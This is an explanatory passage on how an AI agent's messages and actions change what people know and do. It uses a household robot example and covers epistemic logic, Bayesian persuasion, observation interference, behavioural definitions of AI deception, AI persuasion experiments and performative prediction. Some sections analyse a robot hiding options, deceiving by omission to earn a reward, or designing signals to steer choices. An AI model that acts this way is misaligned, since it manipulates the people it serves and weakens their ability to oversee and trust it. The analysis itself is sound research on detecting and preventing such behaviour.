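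Of three children, Anne, Bob and Cath, only Anne and Bob are muddy. Each child can be dirty or clean, so there are eight possible worlds. The father's statement deletes the one in which all are clean. Nobody moves at the first request, because Anne sees Bob's mud and Bob sees Anne's. If only one child were muddy, that child would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward. The children's failure to move therefore deletes the three worlds with only one muddy child, leaving four. Anne now knows that she is muddy, because Bob would have stepped forward if she were clean. Bob knows that he is muddy by the same reasoning.

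Every child could already see at least one muddy face, so the father told them a fact they all knew. His statement still gave Anne new information, because until then she could not be sure that Bob knew it. The children's failure to move also worked as an announcement.

### Private messages and lies

Most messages from a household robot go to one person. Baltag and colleagues represent these messages with an *event model*, which describes uncertainty about what is happening, just as an ordinary model describes uncertainty about the facts. It contains the events that might be taking place, a *precondition* that must be true for each event to occur, and a relation for each person showing which events they consider possible.

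Suppose the inhabitant has a lodger. The afternoon will be mixed, and the robot tells only the inhabitant, by text, that it will not be dull. The event model has two events: the text, whose precondition is that the afternoon will not be dull, and "nothing happens", which has no precondition. The inhabitant knows that the text arrived, but the lodger thinks that nothing has happened.

The *product update* combines the two models. Each new world is a pair of an old world and an event whose precondition holds there. A person considers the pair (w′, e′) possible at (w, e) if they considered w′ possible at w and e′ possible at e. The household model grows from three worlds to five, because the text can be paired with a sunny or mixed afternoon and "nothing happens" can be paired with any of the three. In the actual world, (mixed, text), the inhabitant considers possible only the two worlds with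 a text, and so knows that the afternoon will not be dull. Because the text was private, the lodger considers possible only the three worlds without one, and wrongly believes that the inhabitant knows no more than before.

What each person learns from an action can depend heavily on who sees what. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) describes a "semi-private" case in which Ayla flips a coin and looks at it while Blair watches her look. Blair learns that Ayla knows how the coin landed, but does not learn the result. The lodger is in Blair's position if they see the inhabitant reading the robot's forecast. In *Logics of communication and change*, van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi (2006) use the same kind of update to analyse a series of emails with "cc" and "bcc" lines.

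The rule for public announcements is not enough to handle lies. If the robot says "it will not be dull" on a dull day, the "if" part of the rule is false, so the whole condition is true for every ψ and the logic gives no usable account of what happens next. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) uses *believed* announcements, which can be false. These keep every world in the model and change only which worlds the hearers consider possible. On the dull day, the inhabitant no longer considers the actual world possible. Strictly speaking, the relation now represents belief rather than knowledge, because it violates Moore's condition that nobody can know something false.

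Believed announcements give implausible results when the hearer is already sure that the announcement is false. If the inhabitant has looked at the cloud pictures and is sure that the afternoon will be dull, the robot's announcement to the contrary removes the only world they considered possible. With no worlds left, they believe every sentence, because the definition of belief requires only that a sentence be true in all the worlds they consider possible. A real person would conclude that the robot was wrong.

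### Changing facts and changing knowledge

The product update described so far does not change the weather or the battery. To cover actions that change facts, a review of *Logics of communication and change* explains, van Benthem and colleagues used *substitutions*, which give some of the model's basic sentences new truth values. Charging becomes an event that sets "the reserve is in the home battery" to false. The modeller specifies separately who notices the event, using the relation between events.

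This separation makes silent charging possible again. If the inhabitant is out when the robot charges, they think nothing has happened. They still believe, as they did before, that the reserve is in the battery, but this is now false, so they no longer know it. The robot has removed this knowledge without sending a message or changing anything in the inhabitant's mind.

Under the definition of knowledge used here, a fact can change without a person noticing, which alters what they know without changing their beliefs. Defining informative actions as all those that change what a human knows would then include silent charging, which nobody intends. The phrase "provides information" excludes it. A workable definition therefore has to require that the person's beliefs change because they perceive something the agent did.

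### From worlds to probabilities

*Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (2021) describes knowledge in these models as all-or-nothing. After the announcement that it will not be dull, two worlds remain, but the logic does not distinguish an inhabitant who thinks sun likely from one who thinks it barely possible. Bayes' rule supplies the missing degrees:

Pr(sky | message) = Pr(message | sky) × Pr(sky) / Pr(message)

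Suppose the inhabitant starts with the probabilities from the household example (0.5 for sunny, 0.3 for mixed and 0.2 for dull) and knows that the robot says "it will not be dull" exactly when this is true of the afternoon. The message then has a probability of 0.8. Hearing it raises the inhabitant's probability of sun to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and of a mixed sky to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and lowers that of a dull sky to 0. If the inhabitant also knows that the robot has waited, they can now be certain of power in the evening. If they know that it has charged, their probability of power rises only from 0.5 to 0.625.

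The same calculation can be done in the situation calculus. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) surveys ways of adding probabilities to this calculus. In one of these, according to *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework* (2022), every situation has a weight and every action has a likelihood in each situation. Multiplying the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by the likelihoods 1, 1 and 0, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, again gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

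Probabilities also account sensibly for distrust. Suppose the inhabitant thinks that the robot also says "it will not be dull" on half of the dull afternoons. The message then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the probability of a dull sky falls from 0.2 to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If a second source repeated the message, and was just as unreliable but made its mistakes independently, the probability of a dull sky would fall to about 0.06. If the inhabitant thinks that the robot says this whatever the weather, the message does not change the probabilities.

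The effect of a true message depends on more than its words. If the robot always says "it will be sunny" when it can, and says "it will not be dull" only before a mixed afternoon, an inhabitant who knows this habit will conclude from "it will not be dull" that the sky will certainly be mixed. If the robot has charged, the probability of power in the evening is then 0 instead of 0.625. To calculate an informative action's effect, a modeller therefore needs to know when else the robot would have said the same thing, or at least what the hearer thinks about that.

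A robot can also inform people by staying silent. In the original case, the robot speaks before every sunny or mixed afternoon, so an inhabitant who hears nothing can be sure the afternoon will be dull. Under Definition 2 the robot has not acted, but the inhabitant's probability for a dull sky has risen from 0.2 to 1.

### Telling and convincing

The hearer's role raises a difficulty for the claim that a successful action must change the state of the environment or the people in it. If nobody reads or believes the robot's warning, it doesn't change what anyone knows about the weather. Whether the robot performed an informative action would then depend on somebody else.

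Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed a neat way round this. They wanted a program to plan what it says with the same machinery it uses to plan movements, so they wrote speech acts as operators like those of STRIPS. They drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the act performed *in* saying something, such as warning, from the act performed *by* saying it, such as frightening someone. A speaker controls only the first. Cohen and Perrault accordingly divided the business of passing on a proposition P between two operators. In household terms, INFORM is:

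- Preconditions: the robot believes P; the robot wants to inform the inhabitant of P
- Effect: the inhabitant believes that the robot believes P

CONVINCE is the second step:

- Precondition: the inhabitant believes that the robot believes P
- Effect: the inhabitant believes P

An inhabitant can thus refuse to believe P without undoing the INFORM. The operators use belief throughout because what people say depends on what they take to be true. Cohen and Perrault acknowledge that the precondition of CONVINCE is too weak, since a hearer may want to know why the robot believes P. They suggest requiring the hearer to accept reasons for P, and perhaps reasons for those reasons.

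Cohen and Perrault set no precondition that the hearer be ignorant of P. They rely instead on a general planning rule that an agent should not include an action whose effects it believes will hold anyway. An agent can therefore tell people what they already know, but doing so is usually pointless.

Applied to the message "it will not be dull", the two operators sort the awkward cases like this:

| The inhabitant | INFORM takes effect | CONVINCE takes effect |
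|---|---|---|
| reads the message and believes it | yes | yes |
| thinks the robot is mistaken | yes | no |
| thinks the robot is lying | no | no |
| knew it already | yes, unless they also knew that the robot believed it | nothing left to change |
| never reads the message | no | no |

Cohen and Perrault assume that hearers can hear and speakers can speak, so their theory does not cover the last case. The third case is a bigger problem, because an inhabitant who thinks the robot is a liar does not come to believe that the robot believes P. Even INFORM therefore depends partly on the hearer.

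The simplest way to repair the 2021 definition is to count sending the message as the action and to include what the inhabitant learns from it in Eff. Eff may already be probabilistic, so nothing needs to be added to the definition. If the inhabitant reads nine out of ten messages and believes all they read, then with probability 0.9 they learn from the announcement that the afternoon will not be dull, and with probability 0.1 they learn nothing. The robot has acted in both cases, and an inspector would also want to record it that way. The drawback is that nearly every message meets the requirement of a changed state, because even a message nobody reads changes the state of the phone.

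### Hearers who reason perfectly

All the logical treatments unrealistically imply that the hearer knows every logical consequence of what they know. This is because they treat a person as knowing whatever is true in every world the person considers possible, and the consequences of what the person knows are true in all those worlds too. The muddy children puzzle, in the version mentioned above, stipulates that the children are "perfect logicians". Cohen and Perrault, who take this model of belief from Jaakko Hintikka, call it elegant but too strong.

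Assuming that people reason perfectly distorts which messages are worth sending for a household robot. Suppose the inhabitant knows how the battery works, and the robot tells them that it charged at noon and that the afternoon will be mixed. It follows that there will be no power for the oven. In a model with perfect reasoners, adding "you will not be able to cook this evening" doesn't change what the inhabitant knows about dinner. But a busy person may well miss the consequence, so this could be the only one of the three messages that matters to them. A Bayesian model of the hearer is no more realistic here, because someone who updates correctly on the first two messages already gives dinner in the evening a probability of 0.

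In these models, people also never forget. Under Scherl and Levesque's axiom, once a person has ruled out a situation, it stays ruled out. *Forgetting in Action*, by Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues, adds forgetting actions to the situation calculus, so that an agent can lose knowledge as well as gain it. A modeller could use these actions to describe an inhabitant who reads the warning at noon and has forgotten it by six.

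### Physical acts that inform

Cohen and Perrault begin their paper with Paul Grice's example of slamming a door in someone's face. The slam moves the door, and it also communicates anger if the other person realises that the slammer wanted them to see it as anger. A door that slams in the wind communicates nothing, although the person behind it still learns that it has shut.

A physical act can inform someone even when the agent doesn't intend it to. The forecast-following robot, for example, charges only before sunny afternoons. An inhabitant who knows its program can be certain of sun if they see it plug itself in and can rule sun out if it waits, although the robot sends no message in either case. Van Benthem and colleagues' events allow the charging to be listed as a single action with one effect on the battery and another on the inhabitant's beliefs. Scherl and Levesque's strict division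 doesn't allow this.

Other acts keep people from learning things. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) separates actions that alter the world from sensing and announcements, and it counts distracting someone so that they do not look into a box as an action that alters the world. The distraction does not change the box, its contents, or what the person believes. It keeps the person from learning what they would have learned by looking.

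### Observation interference

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) turns that comparison into a definition. In an *assistance game*, two players, a human and an AI assistant, receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn this. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the world.

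The definition of an *observation-interfering* action uses the statistician David Blackwell's way of comparing signals. Signal A is at least as informative as signal B if someone who has only A could produce B from it, possibly using random numbers, without knowing the state of the world. For example, someone can make a blurred photograph from a sharp one, but not the reverse. An action is observation-interfering if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative signal.

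Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant may have to interfere with what the human sees, even when it wants what the human wants. This differs from the case of a person deciding alone, who cannot lose by having more information if they use it well. In their example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those will work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones will work but cannot tell the user. It can only hide entries from the list, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, all but one of which interfere. Its best action is to hide the versions that will not work, so that the user picks one that will.

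In an equivalent household case, the robot has waited, knows whether the afternoon will be dull, and cannot send a message. Its app lists the hours when the kitchen is free, and the inhabitant cooks in the evening whenever that time is listed. If the list is complete every day, expected utility is 0.8. If the robot hides the evening on dull days, the inhabitant cooks early on those days, and expected utility rises to 0.96, the most that a perfect forecast could achieve.

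The apparent conflict with the value of information disappears once the human's knowledge of the assistant's policy is taken into account. If a user knows only that some entries are missing, they learn less than they would from the full list. But if they know that the assistant hides exactly the versions that won't work, they can tell which ones will. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, at the level of whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for each player, that avoids it. Under this second definition, inaction can also be interference. For example, if the assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the human would reveal this and change nothing else, so not trying it withholds information.

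When communication from the assistant to the human is effortless and unlimited, the assistant does not need to hide entries, because it can say what it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication removes this need in practice, because reading messages takes time and effort, and people and machines do not always understand each other.

They find two other reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere, both of which depend on how the human behaves:

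- The assistant may want to learn the human's preferences. A user choosing between two similar computers reveals nothing about a third kind. If the assistant makes one of them look like that third kind, the user's choice shows which they prefer, and the assistant can use this later.
- The human may make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the better of two options more reliably when the gap between them is larger. One command-line setting is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better.

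With the summary, the user always compares an expected 4 with 0. In the model's standard case, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, they compare 7 with 0 half the time and almost always choose correctly. The other half of the time, they compare 1 with 0 and choose correctly only 73.1% of the time. The average is 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. This result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work.

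They also ran a simulation in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers. The person sees one, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide the person's number for some products to steer them away. When the assistant saw nothing that the person could not, each additional number it hid lowered the average payoff. The more the assistant saw, the more it could raise the payoff by hiding numbers, until the hiding destroyed too much of what the person knew. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide the numbers for all but one product, which amounts to making the choice for them.

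Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty. Knowing the policy is a strong condition. The CUDA example works just as well for a user who assumes the shortened list is complete and so wrongly believes that the hidden versions are unavailable. This belief does no harm on the current computer, where those versions would not have worked, but the user may act on it when setting up another one.

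## Informative actions and what a human does

A warning affects the inhabitant's dinner only if it changes a belief and the new belief changes when they cook. They can receive the warning, believe it and still cook at the same time as they would have without it. If they do cook at a different time, the state of the battery determines whether that time is better than the old one.

So far, the household example has assumed that a warned inhabitant cooks early and an unwarned one cooks in the evening, which skips the middle of this chain. Suppose instead that the inhabitant chooses the hour with the higher expected utility given their beliefs, and may choose either if the two are equal. Cooking early has a certain utility of 0.8. Cooking in the evening has a utility of 1 with power and 0 without it, so the inhabitant cooks in the evening if they believe the probability of power is above 0.8,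 and early if they believe it is below 0.8.

### What a forecast is worth

Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced information value theory in 1966. As *The Value of Information in War* explains, it measures the expected gain from the better decisions that new information makes possible. For messages m and cooking times c, the value of information is

Σₘ Pr(m) × max_c E[u(c) | m] − max_c E[u(c)]

The first term is the expected utility of someone who hears the message before choosing, and the second is that of someone who chooses without it.

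If the inhabitant knows the robot has waited, either hour is worth 0.8 without a forecast. A perfect forecast raises this to 0.96, the same value as when the robot had the forecast and chose whether to warn, so the forecast is worth 0.16. If the inhabitant knows the robot has charged, they cook early without a forecast, for a value of 0.8. With the forecast, they can move dinner to the evening when the sky is sunny, which raises the value to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the forecast is worth only 0.10.

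The forecast also reduces the loss from charging. An uninformed inhabitant loses 0.3 from silent charging, but one who knows about both the charging and the weather loses only 0.96 − 0.9 = 0.06.

A vaguer message can lose all its value. "It will not be dull" is worth the full 0.16 after the robot has waited, because it separates the afternoons with power from those without. After the robot has charged, the message is worth nothing, because it raises the probability of power only to 0.625. That is still below 0.8, so the inhabitant cooks early whether or not they hear it.

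The value of information is never negative, since a person who uses a message optimally can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that for someone who misreads the message or gives it the wrong weight, this value is only an upper bound on the benefit. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the available information value people's decisions captured in one experiment. People working alone captured about 15%, and people who could see an AI system's predictions captured about 30%. The predictions themselves contained about 65%, so people who saw them would have captured more than twice as much by copying them.

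### A true message that misleads

Suppose the robot charged while the inhabitant was out, but the inhabitant wrongly believes that it waited. They consider both hours equally good for cooking and have planned to cook early. The robot then truthfully announces that the afternoon will not be dull. The inhabitant concludes that power is certain and cooks in the evening. In fact the probability of power is 0.625, so they have given up a certain 0.8 for an expected 0.625.

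A more detailed forecast would not help. If this inhabitant is told that the afternoon will be mixed, they also cook in the evening and go hungry. With either forecast, their expected utility over all afternoons is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66, compared with 0.8 if they had kept to the original plan. The guarantee that information can't hurt assumes that the hearer is right about everything else that bears on the decision, including what the robot did at noon. If the robot adds "and I have charged", the inhabitant cooks early again.

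The damage also depends on the plan that the message replaced. Without any messages, an inhabitant who planned to cook in the evening would have an expected utility of 0.5. If they know that the robot stays silent before dull afternoons, the announcements raise it to 0.66, because they cook early when they hear nothing.

### Persuading someone who is never wrong

Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, change what is feasible for them, or give them information, which he calls persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that even a perfectly rational person who knows the sender's motives can be persuaded.

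Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start from a probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but has to report the full result honestly. Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with one that settles the matter she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results:

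- If the defendant is guilty, it always points to guilt.
- If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7.

The investigation points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Given that result, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

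The prosecutor can't do better, because a rational person's beliefs after a message must average out to the belief they held before it. The judge's probability of guilt can be 0.5 in at most 60% of cases, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the judge's initial probability of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging condition is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce in a rational receiver, and that the sender loses nothing by only sending recommended actions that the receiver always follows.

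With this investigation, the judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as often as she would by acquitting everyone. The investigation provides real information, but the prosecutor has designed it so that the judge gains nothing from it.

A household robot could do the same. Suppose it has charged, the inhabitant knows this, and its designer rewards it for an empty kitchen in the afternoon. Without a forecast, the inhabitant cooks early every day. The robot uses a forecasting program that reports "good" on all sunny afternoons and on a quarter of the others. It passes on every result, and the inhabitant knows how the program works. A "good" result has a probability of 0.625 and raises the probability of power to 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, so the inhabitant is willing to cook in the evening. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. A slightly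 stricter program would make this assumption unnecessary.) The kitchen is empty on 62.5% of afternoons, compared with 50% under a perfect forecast. The inhabitant's expected utility stays at 0.8, whereas a perfect forecast would raise it to 0.9.

The result depends on the sender's commitment to report whatever the investigation finds. If the robot could suppress bad results, the inhabitant would find a report of "good" less credible. An inhabitant who doesn't know how the program works is easier to influence, but may also form false beliefs.

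### When misleading is deceiving

Neither the judge nor this last inhabitant believes anything false, so by most definitions nobody has deceived them. The inhabitant who thought the robot had waited is a harder case. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that applies to machines and refers only to behaviour. It uses causal diagrams with several decision makers. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

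- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about φ, and
- S does not believe φ.

T believes φ if T acts as though they had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had they observed that φ is false. S intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is S's reason for choosing its policy. To test this, a modeller supposes that the outcome is guaranteed whichever policy S chooses, and checks whether some alternative policy would then be just as good for S.

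The first example is a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It gets 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target wants to attack only weak signallers and attacks those that retreat. A signaller that always defends gets 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 points on average. One that retreats when weak gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but it would get 3 if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore defends when weak to prevent an attack, and it deceives the target about its strength.

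In the case of the misleading forecast, let φ be "the robot waited". The inhabitant believes φ by the behavioural test, since after the announcement they cook in the evening but would have cooked early if they had seen the robot charge. The belief is false, and a robot that registers its own charging does not hold it. Whether the robot deceives the inhabitant therefore depends on why it made the announcement. If its program sends a weather report every day and has no goal that depends on when the inhabitant cooks, the robot misleads them by accident. If it is rewarded for an empty kitchen and doesn't mention the charging because the omission keeps the inhabitant away until evening, it deceives them, even though everything it announced was true.

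As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, the definition requires only that the target have a false belief, whereas deceiving someone ordinarily means causing one. The inhabitant already thought that the robot had waited before they received any message, so the robot exploited a mistake it had not caused. If φ is "there will be power this evening", the message did help to cause the belief. But that belief is true whenever the sky turns out sunny, so under this definition the same robot with the same motive would deceive the inhabitant on mixed afternoons but not on sunny ones.

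Other definitions drop the condition about intention. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals systematically induce false beliefs that change what people do in the system's favour. An inspector can check this without finding out why the system chose its policy, but the definition also covers a robot whose routine weather reports happen to bring it quiet afternoons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers such behavioural definitions useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining a system's behaviour. For example, they don't distinguish a language model that repeats a common misconception because its training made that continuation likely from one that chooses a falsehood for its misleading effect.

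The distinction also matters for preventing deception. Sahbane and colleagues compared two training methods on two small games. The first removes the sender's influence on the target's decision during training. The second checks each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejects those that fail. Both prevented deception, but in a game where the sender's only useful job was to tell the target something, a sender trained with the first method learned nothing. A household robot trained with that method would have no incentive to warn anyone. The second method checked every possible state of the games, which would be impossible in a real house.

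### How far conversation moves people

Formal models of persuasion assume that people weigh messages correctly, so only experiments can show how much an AI system's messages change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI system, a human persuader or a control chat on a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

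| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control chat, in points | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for a second study after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

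The AI's persuasive lead over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and typing speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is good evidence that volume matters, but the limits changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the claims alone.

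The number of *accurate* claims was a poorer predictor, at 75%. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much of what they heard was inaccurate (0.05). Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor produced the evidence and discounts it accordingly. These participants didn't know how their partner had produced the claims, and their answers suggest that they rarely made up for this by judging the claims themselves.

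The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The messages therefore affected what people did, though the sum involved was very small.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new donation. An inspector who lists "changes the person's opinion" as an effect of an informative action therefore has to add a date.

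### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also respond to predictions about themselves, and their response can make a prediction true or false. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. In causal terms this is the distribution under an intervention that sets the model's parameters. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its *performative risk* is its average error on the cases it helps to bring about:

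PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of all models on the distribution it produces. Retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model again, so those data cannot refute the claim that it is the best, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) in substance argues.

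The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In one version of their example, a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a more confident forecast makes heads more likely. A second coin works the same way, with tails in place of heads. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It forecasts 0.75, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts about 0.83, and heads come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Minimising error can therefore reward a model for influencing people as well as for understanding them.

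Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in outcomes. The household can violate the last condition. Suppose the robot charges every day without telling anyone and publishes a probability θ that dinner will fail. The inhabitant, who has no other information, cooks early if θ exceeds 0.2. Half of all dinners failed before the first forecast, so the robot publishes 0.5. The inhabitant then cooks early every day and no dinner fails. After retraining on these data, the robot publishes 0, the inhabitant goes back to cooking in the evening, and half the dinners fail again.

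No forecast in this example is stable, because any forecast above 0.2 makes the failure rate 0 and any forecast below 0.2 makes it 0.5. Performative risk is lowest for a forecast just above 0.2, which is just high enough to make the inhabitant cook early.

The first forecast of 0.5 was badly wrong in retrospect, but it raised the inhabitant's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. Performative risk measures only error, so it doesn't capture this gain. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework also doesn't include the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't express the effect of introducing one. Determining what the forecast did to the household requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

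### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Conversely, a forecast can stay accurate because it does harm. The main result of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes when this happens in medicine.

In their example, a hospital wants to avoid overtreating patients with end-stage cancer, so it decides to give radiotherapy only to those whom a model expects to live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours don't survive as long, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited.

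The usual check on such a model is its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Invented numbers show how the check can mislead. Suppose that the two types of tumour are equally common, that the hospital used to treat everyone, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
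|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy has caused the death of one patient in ten, but the model looks better than before because the policy has widened the gap the model predicts.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a rising AUC is a bad sign depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and on whether they now treat patients with good or bad prospects. If doctors used to treat no one and now give an effective drug to high-risk patients, those patients do better, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping patients.

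Another common check is whether the model is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% do survive. This check would detect the problem in the table, where the model still predicts 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has changed no treatment that affects outcomes. Every useful model therefore fails the check at some point, and a failure does not show whether the model helps or harms patients. If the hospital responds by retraining, the new model predicts 70% and 30%, and the same patients go untreated. The predictions now match the results exactly, so the harmful policy has become performatively stable.

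These results are theorems and simulations, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy that treated all patients alike. They show that the error is possible under ordinary assumptions, but don't estimate how many hospitals have made it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

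### Human judgment, AI output and the final decision

In the radiotherapy example the hospital follows the model automatically, but elsewhere a doctor may see a prediction and overrule it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe this second case with four yes-or-no variables: the truth X, the person's own judgment H, the AI system's output A and the final decision F. Three digits record whether H, A and F, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person stuck to their view.

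They speak of *synergy* if the final decision is right more often than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose that the final decision always follows the two when they agree. It can then beat the AI only by departing from it in the right cases, and beat the person only by departing from them in the right cases. Synergy therefore holds exactly when

Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100)

The first inequality means that people who overrule the AI are right more often than wrong. The second means the same for people who give up their own view for the AI's. Neither measures how accurate the person or the AI is overall.

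Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven existing clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's output and then decided. Synergy occurred in three, with gains of about 1.5, 3 and 9%. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were wrong at least as often as they were right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The results fit that explanation, but seven uncontrolled studies can't establish the cause. A more accurate AI also makes fewer errors to correct, and all four studies without synergy used simulated AI systems, while the two with real systems both showed synergy. The largest gain came from seven orthopaedists who looked at only 12 X-ray images.

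Counting right and wrong decisions also ignores how much utility each mistake loses. Suppose the robot has charged, so there is power on half of all evenings. An inhabitant who always cooks early and one who always cooks in the evening each choose the better hour half the time. But the first has an expected utility of 0.8 and the second 0.5, because cooking early when the evening will have power loses only 0.2, while waiting for the evening when there is no power loses 0.8.

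## Measuring the effect of an action

The statement that silent charging lowers the inhabitant's expected utility by 0.3 compares charging with waiting. Any measure of an effect needs such a comparison. For an outcome y, an action a and a reference action a*, the *total causal effect* is

Pr(y | do(a)) − Pr(y | do(a*))

If a is silent charging, a* is silent waiting, and y is a dinner in the evening, the difference is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. For a quantity such as utility, we subtract averages instead of probabilities.

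This formula describes afternoons in general. An inspector who investigates one particular afternoon already knows how it went, and needs the *total counterfactual effect*. If τ is the record of what happened and a is an action the robot did not take, it is

Pr(y would have occurred under a | τ) − Pr(y | τ)

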